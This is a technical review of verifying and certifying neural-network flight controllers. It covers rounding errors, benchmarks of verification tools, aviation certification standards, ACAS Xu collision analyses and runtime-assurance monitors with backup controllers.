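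Such tools can find faults that do not exist in the equations. The activation function x/(|x| + 1), called SoftSign, always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. The example comes from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half the programs satisfied their assertions. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

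| Tool | Correct | False alarms | Missed violations | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. The ten missed violations are the most serious errors, because in those cases a tool reported a faulty program as safe. Some of the false alarms came from functions in the C mathematics library, such as the exponential, whose source code the tools did not have. Supplying that code removed nearly all the wrong answers CBMC and Pinaka had given on programs that call such functions, which a ReLU network doesn't need.

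The results for controllers are worse than the average. The benchmark includes 296 programs based on networks trained to balance a pole, bring an aircraft into formation or dock a spacecraft, with 64 to 256 units per hidden layer. CBMC solved 80, and the other seven tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 programs that model how systems such as an F-16's ground collision avoidance system evolve. In a family of networks with two to four inputs, ESBMC could prove a property only when the layers had four units, though it sometimes found violations in networks with wider layers. These tools therefore probably can't verify the quadrotor network of Hegre and colleagues yet.

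Progress has been uneven. ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers before its developers learned of the problem from an earlier version of the benchmark, and none in 2024. The 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but gave ten wrong answers. In 2026 it gave no wrong answers but solved only 114 programs. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, though they ran it without changes.

Their benchmark also gives a rough idea of how often rounding changes an answer. Tools had reported violations for 208 of the properties they took from VNN-COMP, and 206 of these violations also occurred in the C code. So a counterexample for the exact network usually, but not always, applies to the program.

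Although software verifiers have performed poorly, a verifier for finite-precision networks could in theory scale about as well as present verifiers do for exact ones. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that if the property consists of linear inequalities, checking a finite-precision network belongs to the same complexity class, NP, as checking an exact one. Checking properties of individual bits belongs to a class that is probably harder.

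### Fixed-point networks

In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions usually does not affect the sum, because adding integers is exact unless the result overflows. Even if overflow wraps, the final sum is the same in any order. The order can matter if overflow saturates. In an 8-bit register that saturates at 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right, but 100 if the subtraction comes first.

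Rounding then happens mainly when the program multiplies two numbers and shortens the product to fit the format. If the program rounds to the nearest value, the error is at most half a step, however large the product is. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) uses this limit to bound the error of each unit, by adding up the errors from its inputs, multiplications and added constant.

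Suppose the invented network above uses a step of 1/4096, its inputs and weights fit the format exactly, and the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most 4. A unit in the first layer rounds 15 products, so it is off by at most 7.5 steps. The second layer can multiply that error by 4, and rounding its 64 products adds up to 32 steps, so its bound is 62 steps. The bound for the output layer is 4 × 62 + 16 = 264 steps, or about 0.064. If the processor instead keeps the products at full length in a wider register and rounds once per unit, the bounds for the three layers are 0.5, 2.5 and 10.5 steps, and ε falls to 0.0026. The stored numbers need no extra bits.

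Engineers can also work backwards from the error they can accept. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) uses an optimiser to choose the number of bits for each operation while guaranteeing a given error bound. The paper reports that the method handles more networks than earlier tools that give the same kind of guarantee, takes much less time, and produces code that runs in fewer clock cycles on a programmable chip. For a controller, the error bound would come from the stability budget.

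Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, calculate tighter bounds with zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a list of error terms. Two values that depend on the same error share a term, so the errors can cancel where plain intervals would add them. On the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, the more precise version of their analysis gave error bounds about 70–85% narrower than an earlier tool, QEBVerif, and took 65–80% less time. These figures apply to the two smallest input regions they tested. A stability proof needs ε over the whole proved region, so an analyst would have to cover that region with many small boxes and take the largest bound.

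Exact encodings of the arithmetic need no bound on the rounding error. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach behind the tool QNNVerifier. The approach replaces every addition and multiplication in the C code with a function that reproduces the fixed-point operation bit for bit. These functions come from the work of Chaves and colleagues on conventional digital controllers. ESBMC then searches for an input that violates the property.

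Sena and colleagues show why this matters with a network of two hidden units,

ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂),

whose output must be at least 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. With six binary digits after the point, they get about 2.69, which violates the requirement. That result comes from cutting off the extra digits of the inputs. Rounding the inputs to the nearest step would give 0.75 and 0.5, and the output would be 2.75. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't determine whether the property holds, and the analysis must use the same rounding rule as the program.

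They approximate smooth activation functions with lookup tables. A table for the logistic function between −20 and 20 needs 1,001 entries to be accurate to within 0.01.

The drawback of an exact check is its computing time. Sena and colleagues verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour, after adding bounds on the intermediate values to narrow the search. They tested classifiers for flowers and small images, so their result doesn't contradict ESBMC's poor performance on the controllers in the later benchmark. An exact check also applies to only one format. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that adding bits can reduce a network's robustness as well as increase it, so engineers can't assume that a finer format is safe because a coarser one passed. A bound on ε from the layer-by-layer method, however, shrinks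 steadily as the step gets finer.

### From classifiers to control loops

Most of this research concerns classifiers, whose answer stays the same as long as the highest score stays highest. A controller passes every error in its output on to the plant, so the bounds on output error carry over directly to flight control, but the certificates and accuracy figures do not. Even the controller-based programs in the benchmark of Manino and colleagues check one evaluation of the network at a time, without the plant.

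Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar's *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* does include the plant. Its framework, Nexus, calculates which states the system can reach if errors in the controller stay within a bound. It then generates fixed-point code that keeps the network's rounding errors within that bound. The reachability calculation, like others that proceed step by step, usually covers only a limited number of steps.

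*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) removes the time limit. It treats control as a game between a demon, which chooses the control actions, and an angel, which disturbs the sensor readings, the calculation and the commands by up to a fixed amount. The proof has to show that the system stays safe whatever the angel does. A tool that chooses fixed-point formats then produces a network whose errors stay within the angel's limit. The paper applies the method to examples from cars and aircraft. Teuber's earlier proofs with NCubeV and KeYmaera X did not cover rounding errors, because they assumed that the network computes with real numbers.

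Both works prove only safety, not that the system returns to its target. The inequality Lε ≤ κρ would support a similar proof of practical stability, with the level set V < ρ as the safe region and ε as the angel's limit. The fixed-point tool could then take the largest permissible ε as its error bound. However, the tool produces source code, so one would still need to show that compilation preserves the guarantee.

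## Aviation rules for trained networks

Europe and the United States have no agreed way to approve a trained network for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft. DO-178C still works for the C code that evaluates a network, for the compiler and for tests on the flight computer, but not for the weights, because it depends on people choosing every detail of a program to meet a requirement. EASA, the European regulator, is therefore writing additional guidance, and so is a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards organisation.

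### Weights that no requirement explains

In the toy controller, 1 − ReLU(0.3x + 1) + ReLU(0.3x − 1), an engineer could trace the factor 0.3 to a required gain and each 1 to the actuator's limits. But the formula

1 − 0.5·ReLU(0.6x + 2) + ReLU(0.3x − 1)

gives exactly the same commands, because doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output. So even requirements that completely determine the controller's behaviour do not determine its weights. The same rescaling works for each of the 96 hidden units in the quadrotor network of Hegre and colleagues, and units in the same layer can also swap places. Which of these equivalent networks comes out of training depends partly on random starting values. Nobody can write a low-level requirement that explains why one weight is 0.6 and not 0.3.

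Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe another problem, at the top of the chain. A learned function gets its intended behaviour from training, not from statements of what the software "shall" do. EASA (2026) makes a similar point in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The problem is worst for tasks such as recognising a runway in a picture, which nobody can specify with a formula. Flight control is easier to specify, because engineers can require the aircraft to settle at the commanded attitude from every state in a given region. For a controller, then, the chain breaks only below the high-level requirements.

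### Full coverage from one test

The C code for a hidden layer is short:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n_out; i++) {
    float v = bias[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < n_in; j++)
        v += weight[i][j] * in[j];
    out[i] = (v > 0.0f) ? v : 0.0f;   /* ReLU */
}
```

Apart from the loop limits, the code's only decision is whether v is positive. One evaluation of the quadrotor network makes this decision 96 times, so a test from almost any state produces both outcomes. The decision has a single condition, so the same test also achieves MC/DC, the strictest kind of coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that one test case can be enough for 100% coverage. The elevator limiter is a much simpler function but needed five test cases.

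One test would still achieve complete coverage if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers. The test would probably fail, but the coverage report would not show how many more tests the team should run.

The network's function can have too many linear regions to test each one, so counting regions instead of lines of code does not help. With 15 inputs, the 64 units of the first hidden layer can divide the input space into as many as 225 trillion regions, each with its own formula. At 93.4 microseconds per evaluation, testing one state in each of that many regions would take more than 600 years.

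### Weights as parameter data

Developers could put the weights in a parameter data file, as they might do with the limits of 10 and 25 degrees. The evaluation routine would then be ordinary software, with requirements such as "compute the weighted sum of the inputs", and testers could check it with any weights. DO-178C allows developers to verify a parameter file separately from the program, but only if, among other conditions, they can verify all the behaviour that the file's contents cause.

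A reviewer can compare each entry in a table of limits with its requirement, but can check only that a file of weights contains 3,136 ordinary numbers within a declared range and that its checksum matches the approved copy. The file would pass these checks even if two weights had been swapped before the approval.

Whether the weights are correct remains unresolved, and developers can verify this only for the file as a whole. A Lyapunov proof would do so, because it relates the full set of weights to a requirement on the closed loop. A hash of the file, like the one Vehicle stores with a verifier's result, would tie the proof to those exact weights. It is unclear whether an authority would accept the proof and hash in place of tracing each weight.

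A neural network is also harder to update than a table-based controller. A new speed limit alters one entry in a table, but retraining can change every weight in the network, so the developers would have to repeat the whole proof.

### A life cycle with two Vs

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the left side running down from requirements to code and the right side running up through the tests that check each level. EASA's concept paper (second issue, March 2024) and the committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, both add a second V, making a W.

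In the first V, engineers write requirements for the network and define its operational design domain, the range of conditions it must handle. They collect and check data, train the network, and test it against the requirements. In the second V, programmers follow DO-178C to turn the trained network into aircraft software, and they show that the software behaves as the trained network did.

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence from the first V. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this evidence must show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data. Developers also record how they produced each version of the network, from the raw data through the training runs. If a version behaves incorrectly, they can trace it to the data and settings that produced it,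 but they still can't trace the fault to a particular weight.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's proposed third issue, reports that EASA calls the operational domain a "proxy" for traceability. Developers show that an output occurred under declared conditions instead of tracing it to a particular rule. For a controller, the proved level set V < ρ would be a natural domain. EASA also expects developers to give a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. For an image classifier, such a bound is normally statistical, but a Lyapunov proof covers every state in the region, including those absent from training.

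### Describing the network for the programmer

The two Vs meet in the machine learning model description, which specifies exactly what programmers must implement. It contains the network's operations, their order and the weights, but nothing needed only for training. Without it, programmers would have to rely on the training software, whose conventions may not be obvious.

Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, compare two popular training programs, Keras and PyTorch. Image networks often shrink a picture by keeping only the largest value in each small window, after adding a border so that the windows fit. With the setting "same", Keras can add the border only on the right and bottom, whereas PyTorch adds it equally on opposite sides. Converting a network from one program to the other requires a separate step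 that adds the border.

A similar mix-up can occur in a controller without such windows. Keras stores a layer's weights with one row per input, and PyTorch stores them with one row per output. The quadrotor's second hidden layer has 64 × 32 = 2,048 weights either way, so a program that reads them in the wrong order would still get the expected number of values. It would compile and run on time, but it would implement a different controller.

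Gauffriau and colleagues want a person to be able to trace the generated code back to the description. That links every number in the C array to the trained network, but not to a requirement. They also want memory and the order of operations fixed in advance, so that engineers can calculate the worst-case execution time. General-purpose programs for running networks often set both at run time, and may alter the network to make it faster.

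Gauffriau and colleagues chose NNEF as the file format for the description, because NNEF's definition is public and its text files are readable. Most training programs support ONNX instead. Valot, Fabre and colleagues also chose ONNX for the experiments at Airbus Helicopters and Onera in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025).

### From a formula to identical bits

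The draft standard requires semantics preservation between the trained network and the onboard one. In 2023 Gauffriau and colleagues took this to mean that the onboard program must reproduce the training program's results exactly. Valot and colleagues propose a weaker meaning, in which the outputs may differ as long as the onboard program meets every requirement the trained network met. Pagetti worked on both papers.

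Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of replication. Each includes everything in the levels before it:

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still change the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The formulas, over real numbers | The number format |
| 1 | The number format and what happens when a result does not fit | The order of additions, approximations of functions such as the exponential |
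| 2 | The order of every operation and the formula for every approximation | Fused operations, registers with extra digits |
| 3 | How the compiler and the chip carry out each operation | Nothing, so the outputs are identical bit for bit |

The stability proofs from α,β-CROWN apply to level 0. Murray's rounding bounds need only level 1, because they hold for any order of addition. Interval calculations like those Szász and colleagues studied must match the program down to the order of operations. A compiler such as CompCert prevents the changes that separate levels 2 and 3.

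Under Level 3, anything proved or measured about the training program's outputs would also hold on the aircraft. But training usually runs on different hardware from the flight computer, with libraries that change often. A team would have to work out how one version of those libraries orders and rounds its operations, then reproduce this on the flight computer. An earlier attempt to reproduce a network bit for bit took a lot of effort, according to Valot and colleagues. Repeating every check on the flight computer instead also takes a lot of effort, and developers would have to correct the implementation whenever a check failed.

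### An error budget for the program on board

Valot and colleagues avoid both by dividing the permissible error between training and implementation. Let f be the true function, f₁ the trained network and f₂ the program on board. A metric M measures how far a network is from the truth, and R is the largest acceptable value. The engineers then choose a reserve g and a limit ε such that

M(f, f₁) ≤ R − g and |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ ε for every test input x

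together imply

M(f, f₂) ≤ R.

For the mean absolute error, the reserve equals ε. One of the tested networks has a mean absolute error of 0.053, and its designers accept up to 0.07. If the program on board never differs from the trained network by more than 0.017, its mean absolute error can't exceed 0.07.

This lets two teams work separately. The data scientists compare the trained network's outputs with the true values and write ε into the model description. The programmers can then compare their implementation's outputs with the trained network's without knowing the metric or the true values. In the NASA study *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) also call for separate evidence about the trained model and its executable version, but leave open how much evidence is enough.

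The stability budget fits the same scheme. Let M be the largest value of V one step after any state in the region V < ρ, and set R = ρ. The reserve is then κρ, and the condition on ε is again Lε ≤ κρ. A control engineer could therefore write κρ/L into the model description as the limit on ε. The programmer would have to keep ε within that limit but would not need to understand Lyapunov functions.

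This requires ε to be measured from the exact network, but Valot and colleagues measure it from the training program, which itself rounds to 32 bits.

### Two helicopter networks

Valot and colleagues tried the method on two networks that Airbus Helicopters developed. The first estimates the helicopter's weight in flight from 20 quantities measured over 16 time steps. Three LSTM (long short-term memory) layers combine information from different times, and a final ordinary layer produces the estimate. The second network estimates loads on the aircraft using three ordinary layers with ReLU units.

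The permissible ε for each network was the smallest of the values calculated for several metrics. For both networks, the strictest metric was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the network explains. The weight network scored 0.841 where 0.83 was required, which gave an ε of 0.008. The load network scored 0.821 where 0.8 was required, which gave an ε of 0.015.

They then ran 32-bit C code on an NXP T1042, a PowerPC processor for embedded systems, with compiler optimisation turned off. They ran versions in other number formats only on an Intel server, using a modified copy of ONNX Runtime. BF16 in the table is a 32-bit floating-point number with its last 16 bits cut off, which leaves 8 significant binary digits, compared with 11 in the standard 16-bit format.

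| Version | Weight network: largest difference | Verdict | Load network: largest difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point on the T1042 | 0.0000007 | Pass | 0.0000007 | Pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
| BF16 | 0.02 | Fail | 0.01 | Fail |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Pass | 0.01 | Fail |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | Fail | 0.03 | Fail |
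| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | Fail | 0.1 | Fail |

The 32-bit code used less than a ten-thousandth of either budget. A 64-bit version of the weight network was not usefully closer to the trained network. It still differed by 0.0000006, and the training program's own 32-bit rounding accounts for nearly all of that difference.

Two verdicts for the load network look wrong. The BF16 and 14-bit versions are listed as failures, although they differ by 0.01, which is below the limit of 0.015. But the limit is too generous because its formula contains a mistake. Valot and colleagues assume that the effect of rounding on the mean squared error depends on the network's average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. In the worst case, it depends on the average absolute error, in which they do not cancel.

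Suppose a network is 0.1 too high on one sample and 0.1 too low on another, so its average error is zero. If rounding moves each output another 0.01 away from the truth, the mean squared error rises by 0.0021, from 0.01 to 0.0121. The formula allows a rise of only 0.0001.

Using the mean absolute error instead lowers both limits to about 0.003. The two puzzling failures are then correct, and the 16-bit floating-point version of the weight network is right at the limit. Rounding errors are unlikely to line up with a network's own errors in this way, so the true effect is probably much smaller, but a worst-case guarantee has to allow for that possibility. The 32-bit results pass easily with either formula.

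### Differences measured on samples

The larger gap is that Valot and colleagues measured the differences only on test data, using 4,288 samples for the weight network and 2,000 for the load network. They acknowledge this and suggest that later work could prove that the differences stay within ε, or bound the probability of exceeding it. EASA's concept paper limits this check to the test set, but Valot and colleagues doubt that this is always sufficient or appropriate.

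So few samples would give only a weak bound on the probability of a violation. If 4,288 randomly chosen inputs all stay within the limit, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.07% of inputs exceed it. At the quadrotor's rate of about 650 cycles per second, that would still allow one violation roughly every two seconds. Violations are hard to imagine in 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest measured difference is thousands of times smaller than the limit, but they are a real concern in 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves almost no margin.

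The load network has only ReLU units, so rounding analysis could already prove a bound for it. The weight network's LSTM layers use smooth functions, which Murray's theory does not yet cover.

Neither network controls the helicopter. A controller's error affects the next measurement, but an error in a weight estimate does not, because it leaves the helicopter's weight unchanged. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary 32-bit C code can reproduce a trained network closely on an aviation processor, but a metric averaged over independent samples cannot show whether a closed loop is stable.

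### Code generators and a safer ONNX

The programmers generated the load network's C code with two open-source tools, onnx2c and ACETONE, and the results from both differed from the trained network's by the same tiny amount. De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and others introduced ACETONE in 2022 as a predictable framework for running networks in safety-critical systems. It includes a mathematical description of simple networks that reviewers can compare the code with.

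Neither generator supported LSTM layers, so an engineer rebuilt the weight network by hand in SCADE, a design tool from Ansys, and used its code generator. Even the load network's exported ONNX file needed changes before the generators would accept it. According to Valot and colleagues, such changes are always necessary, because each generator supports only some of ONNX's operations.

The export, the changes to the file, the rebuilding in SCADE and the code generation can each introduce an error. Under the usual rules, the developers would have to qualify each tool or check its output. Comparing the final outputs with those of the trained network tests the whole sequence, including the compiler and the chip. This comparison would almost certainly reveal weights in the wrong order, because that error would change most outputs by far more than rounding does. It could miss an error that appears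 only for rare inputs.

ONNX is not yet precise enough. It defines operations by formulas but sometimes omits important details. It also records each number's format without defining what happens on overflow, such as whether the value wraps or saturates.

The SONNX working group has begun to write a safety profile for ONNX that defines the operations more precisely. Until the profile is finished, a model description in ONNX needs supplementary definitions to reach even level 1.

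### What the rules exclude

The draft standard has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments in August 2025. That month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, reported that SAE's first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Unless it has been published since then, applicants in December are still working from a draft.

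EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, which covers trustworthy AI in general. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change after training. Developers may use it only if the hazard analysis gives level C or lower, which means failures that are Major or Minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA said in its second concept paper that it would not initially accept learned components at those levels.

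Primary flight control is normally level A, two levels above the standard's limit, because losing it can mean losing the aircraft. A network like the quadrotor's would fail a second condition because it was trained with reinforcement learning. Designers could avoid this second problem by training a network to imitate a conventional controller, as Fabiani and Goulart did, but the network would still be level A. EASA does not lower the level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

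The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for 30 June 2027. The report is titled a "gap analysis", so it will probably identify what the standard lacks rather than supply rules. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard. EASA has moved somewhat faster. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), which covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and it accepted comments until 12 August. A concept paper is guidance and does not by itself provide a way to get approval at level A.

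Excluding reinforcement learning makes less sense for a controller with a stability proof than for other networks, because the proof depends only on the finished weights, whether labelled examples or trial and error produced them. The ban on networks that keep learning in flight is easier to defend, because the first update would invalidate the proof. The limit to level C is also reasonable, because a proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, and aviation has little of the service experience with learned functions that might reveal missing ones.

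The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small network complies with existing regulations. The network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the software is level D. The FAA also considers drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights suitable for gaining experience.

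According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and not enough on the network that flies. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as precision and sensitivity to small changes in the input, then show that the deployed system meets them. Proofs that extend to the compiled program would suit this approach better than training records. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe only one agreement, for the altitude adviser. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as autonomous flight control.

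## What the proof assumes about the aircraft, and what a runtime monitor adds

Even if the flight computer sends exactly the commands that a stability proof covers, the aircraft may not respond as the equations predict. In the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote, Éric Feron and colleagues (2021) warn that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates any guarantee derived from the model. Compiler proofs and rounding bounds can't fix this, because they only address how well the controller's behaviour is preserved from one form to another.

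### Five assumptions about the world

The toy loop has the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u and the command −0.3x, which the actuator limits to ±1. In every row below, the program is perfect and only the world differs from the model:

| Assumption | What happens instead | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plant: without control, a deviation grows by 10% per step | It grows by 20% | The region of attraction shrinks from 10 to 5 on either side of the target |
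| Disturbance: none | A steady wind adds 0.2 at every step | States above 8 grow without bound |
| Sensor: exact | It reads 1 too high | The state settles at −1.5 instead of zero |
| Timing: the command arrives in the same cycle | It arrives five cycles late | Small oscillations grow by about 3% per step |
| Region: the state stays within 10 of the target | A sudden gust pushes it to 11 | The state keeps growing |

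Engineers can build some of this uncertainty into the proof. They can let the growth rate take any value in a range and add a term for gusts to the decrease condition, as they do for rounding errors. But they still have to base the ranges on wind records or flight tests, and a cautious choice shrinks the region that any proof can cover. If the growth rate might be as high as 20%, no controller with this actuator can guarantee recovery from 5 units or more.

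A worst-case execution time covers only the program's share of the delay, and sensors, data buses and actuators add their own. A proof in discrete steps covers only the instants at which the program runs, not the aircraft's motion between them.

Two models of the same vehicle can conflict before anyone builds hardware. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a controller safe for a car on a single-lane highway, following a written specification in which the brake command always slows the car. The networks supplied with the accompanying simulator used a brake command that only lowered a target speed by 5. After that command, a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15.

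### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for drones show how much a proof about a network alone can leave out. The designers calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a table. They compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 ReLU units. Once a second, the program chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. That network recommends either no turn or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

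Researchers tested early verifiers on ten properties of these networks. One of them is that the network advises a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. That property doesn't guarantee that the turn comes early enough, or that the next advice won't reverse it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore added the motion of both aircraft, under conditions that make collisions easy to avoid. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the drone keeps its speed and follows all advice immediately, so neither sensor noise nor a slow response can cause a collision.

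Their search runs backwards from the collision, which they define as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. They divided all such states into 1.27 million pieces and repeated three steps for each:

1. Calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advice the drone was following.
2. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network really would have given that advice.
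3. If no states remain, nothing leads to this piece. If a remaining state lies beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second.

Step 2 would involve infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The search can then run the networks without analysing their layers. Any collision it finds occurs in the system with rounded inputs, so they replay it on the original system and use a finer grid if the aircraft miss each other.

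The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder catches a slow drone that turns as soon as it can. The second is more worrying, because the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path. In the third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input causes the collision.

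Random testing finds some collisions but misses those at the highest drone speeds. Among 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, about 17 ended in a collision. Even 150 million encounters produced no collision involving a drone faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved that no collisions occur if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, covers only the version with rounded inputs, and checks the distance once per second. At these speeds, two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

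These results concern an early prototype, and the simulated encounters covered all permitted speeds and angles evenly instead of following real traffic, so they don't show that the later, standardised system is unsafe. But even a perfect translation of the prototype into machine code would reproduce these collisions.

Because the method only runs the network, engineers could check the compiled program directly by running it on every grid state. If the aircraft also rounded its inputs to the grid, the check would include all rounding inside the network, and engineers would not need a separate bound on ε.

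### Storing the network's known errors

Compression can also make a network disagree with the table it replaces. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) remove these errors with a second, smaller table. They worked with two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the trained networks on every entry of the original tables and, wherever a network was wrong, stored the correct advice in the second table. The program checks that table first and uses the network only if the table has no matching entry.

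| System | Grid points | Network correct | Networks | Exceptions | Total | Plain array, one byte per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 2.1 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, but that table covers far more situations. The last column, calculated from the number of grid points, gives a fairer comparison. A plain array would hold exactly the same advice in less space than either combined system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, but a plain array could also be reduced to half a byte per point. Networks may save space in the full system, which has over a billion states per subsystem for turns, but this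 experiment doesn't show that they do.

The program is guaranteed to agree with the original table at every grid point. Between grid points, it uses the advice for the nearest grid point, and HCAS has only 41 values for the bearing, about one every 9 degrees. The corrected network also reproduces any advice in the original table that steers two aircraft toward each other.

The approach is attractive for certification because developers test every input the network can receive, so they need no statistical argument about unfamiliar inputs. It requires a correct table and few input variables. The quadrotor network of Hegre and colleagues has 15, and even ten values for each would give 10¹⁵ grid points.

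### A monitor and a backup controller

Runtime assurance leaves the network unproved and places a small conventional program between it and the aircraft. A monitor checks each command, and a backup controller takes over if one is dangerous. The Simplex architecture is the version with a simple switch.

The monitor must switch to the backup controller before the aircraft breaks a limit, while the backup can still keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time.

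Let S be a set of acceptable states that the backup controller b never leaves, so that f(x, b(x)) is in S whenever x is. In each cycle, the monitor takes the network's command u and applies this rule:

If f(x, u) is in S, send u. Otherwise, send b(x).

Either way the next state is in S, so in the model the aircraft stays in S forever, whatever the network does.

Suppose the toy plant must stay within 12 of its target. A state of 11 meets this limit, but even the strongest opposing command takes it to 11.1. The conventional controller u = −0.3x can serve as the backup, and S can be the states within 9 of the target. If the network commands +1 at x = 5, the next state is 6.5 and the monitor lets the command through. At x = 8.5 the same command would lead to 10.35, outside S, so the monitor sends −1 instead and the state falls to 8.35.

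S is a level set of the backup controller's Lyapunov function. The proofs that Feron and others write into conventional control programs can therefore supply the switching condition for an untrusted network. DO-178C also suits the monitor and the backup, because engineers can trace each threshold to a requirement and test each branch.

Small details in the monitor matter. If the network returns NaN, the rule above sends the backup command, because it checks whether the next state is inside S and that check returns false. A check for whether the state is outside S also returns false, so a monitor that used it would pass the NaN on to the actuator. Hobbs and colleagues print one of their example conditions with the inequality reversed, so that the backup would fly in the middle of the safe set and the untrusted controller at the edge, an error that a simple test would expose.

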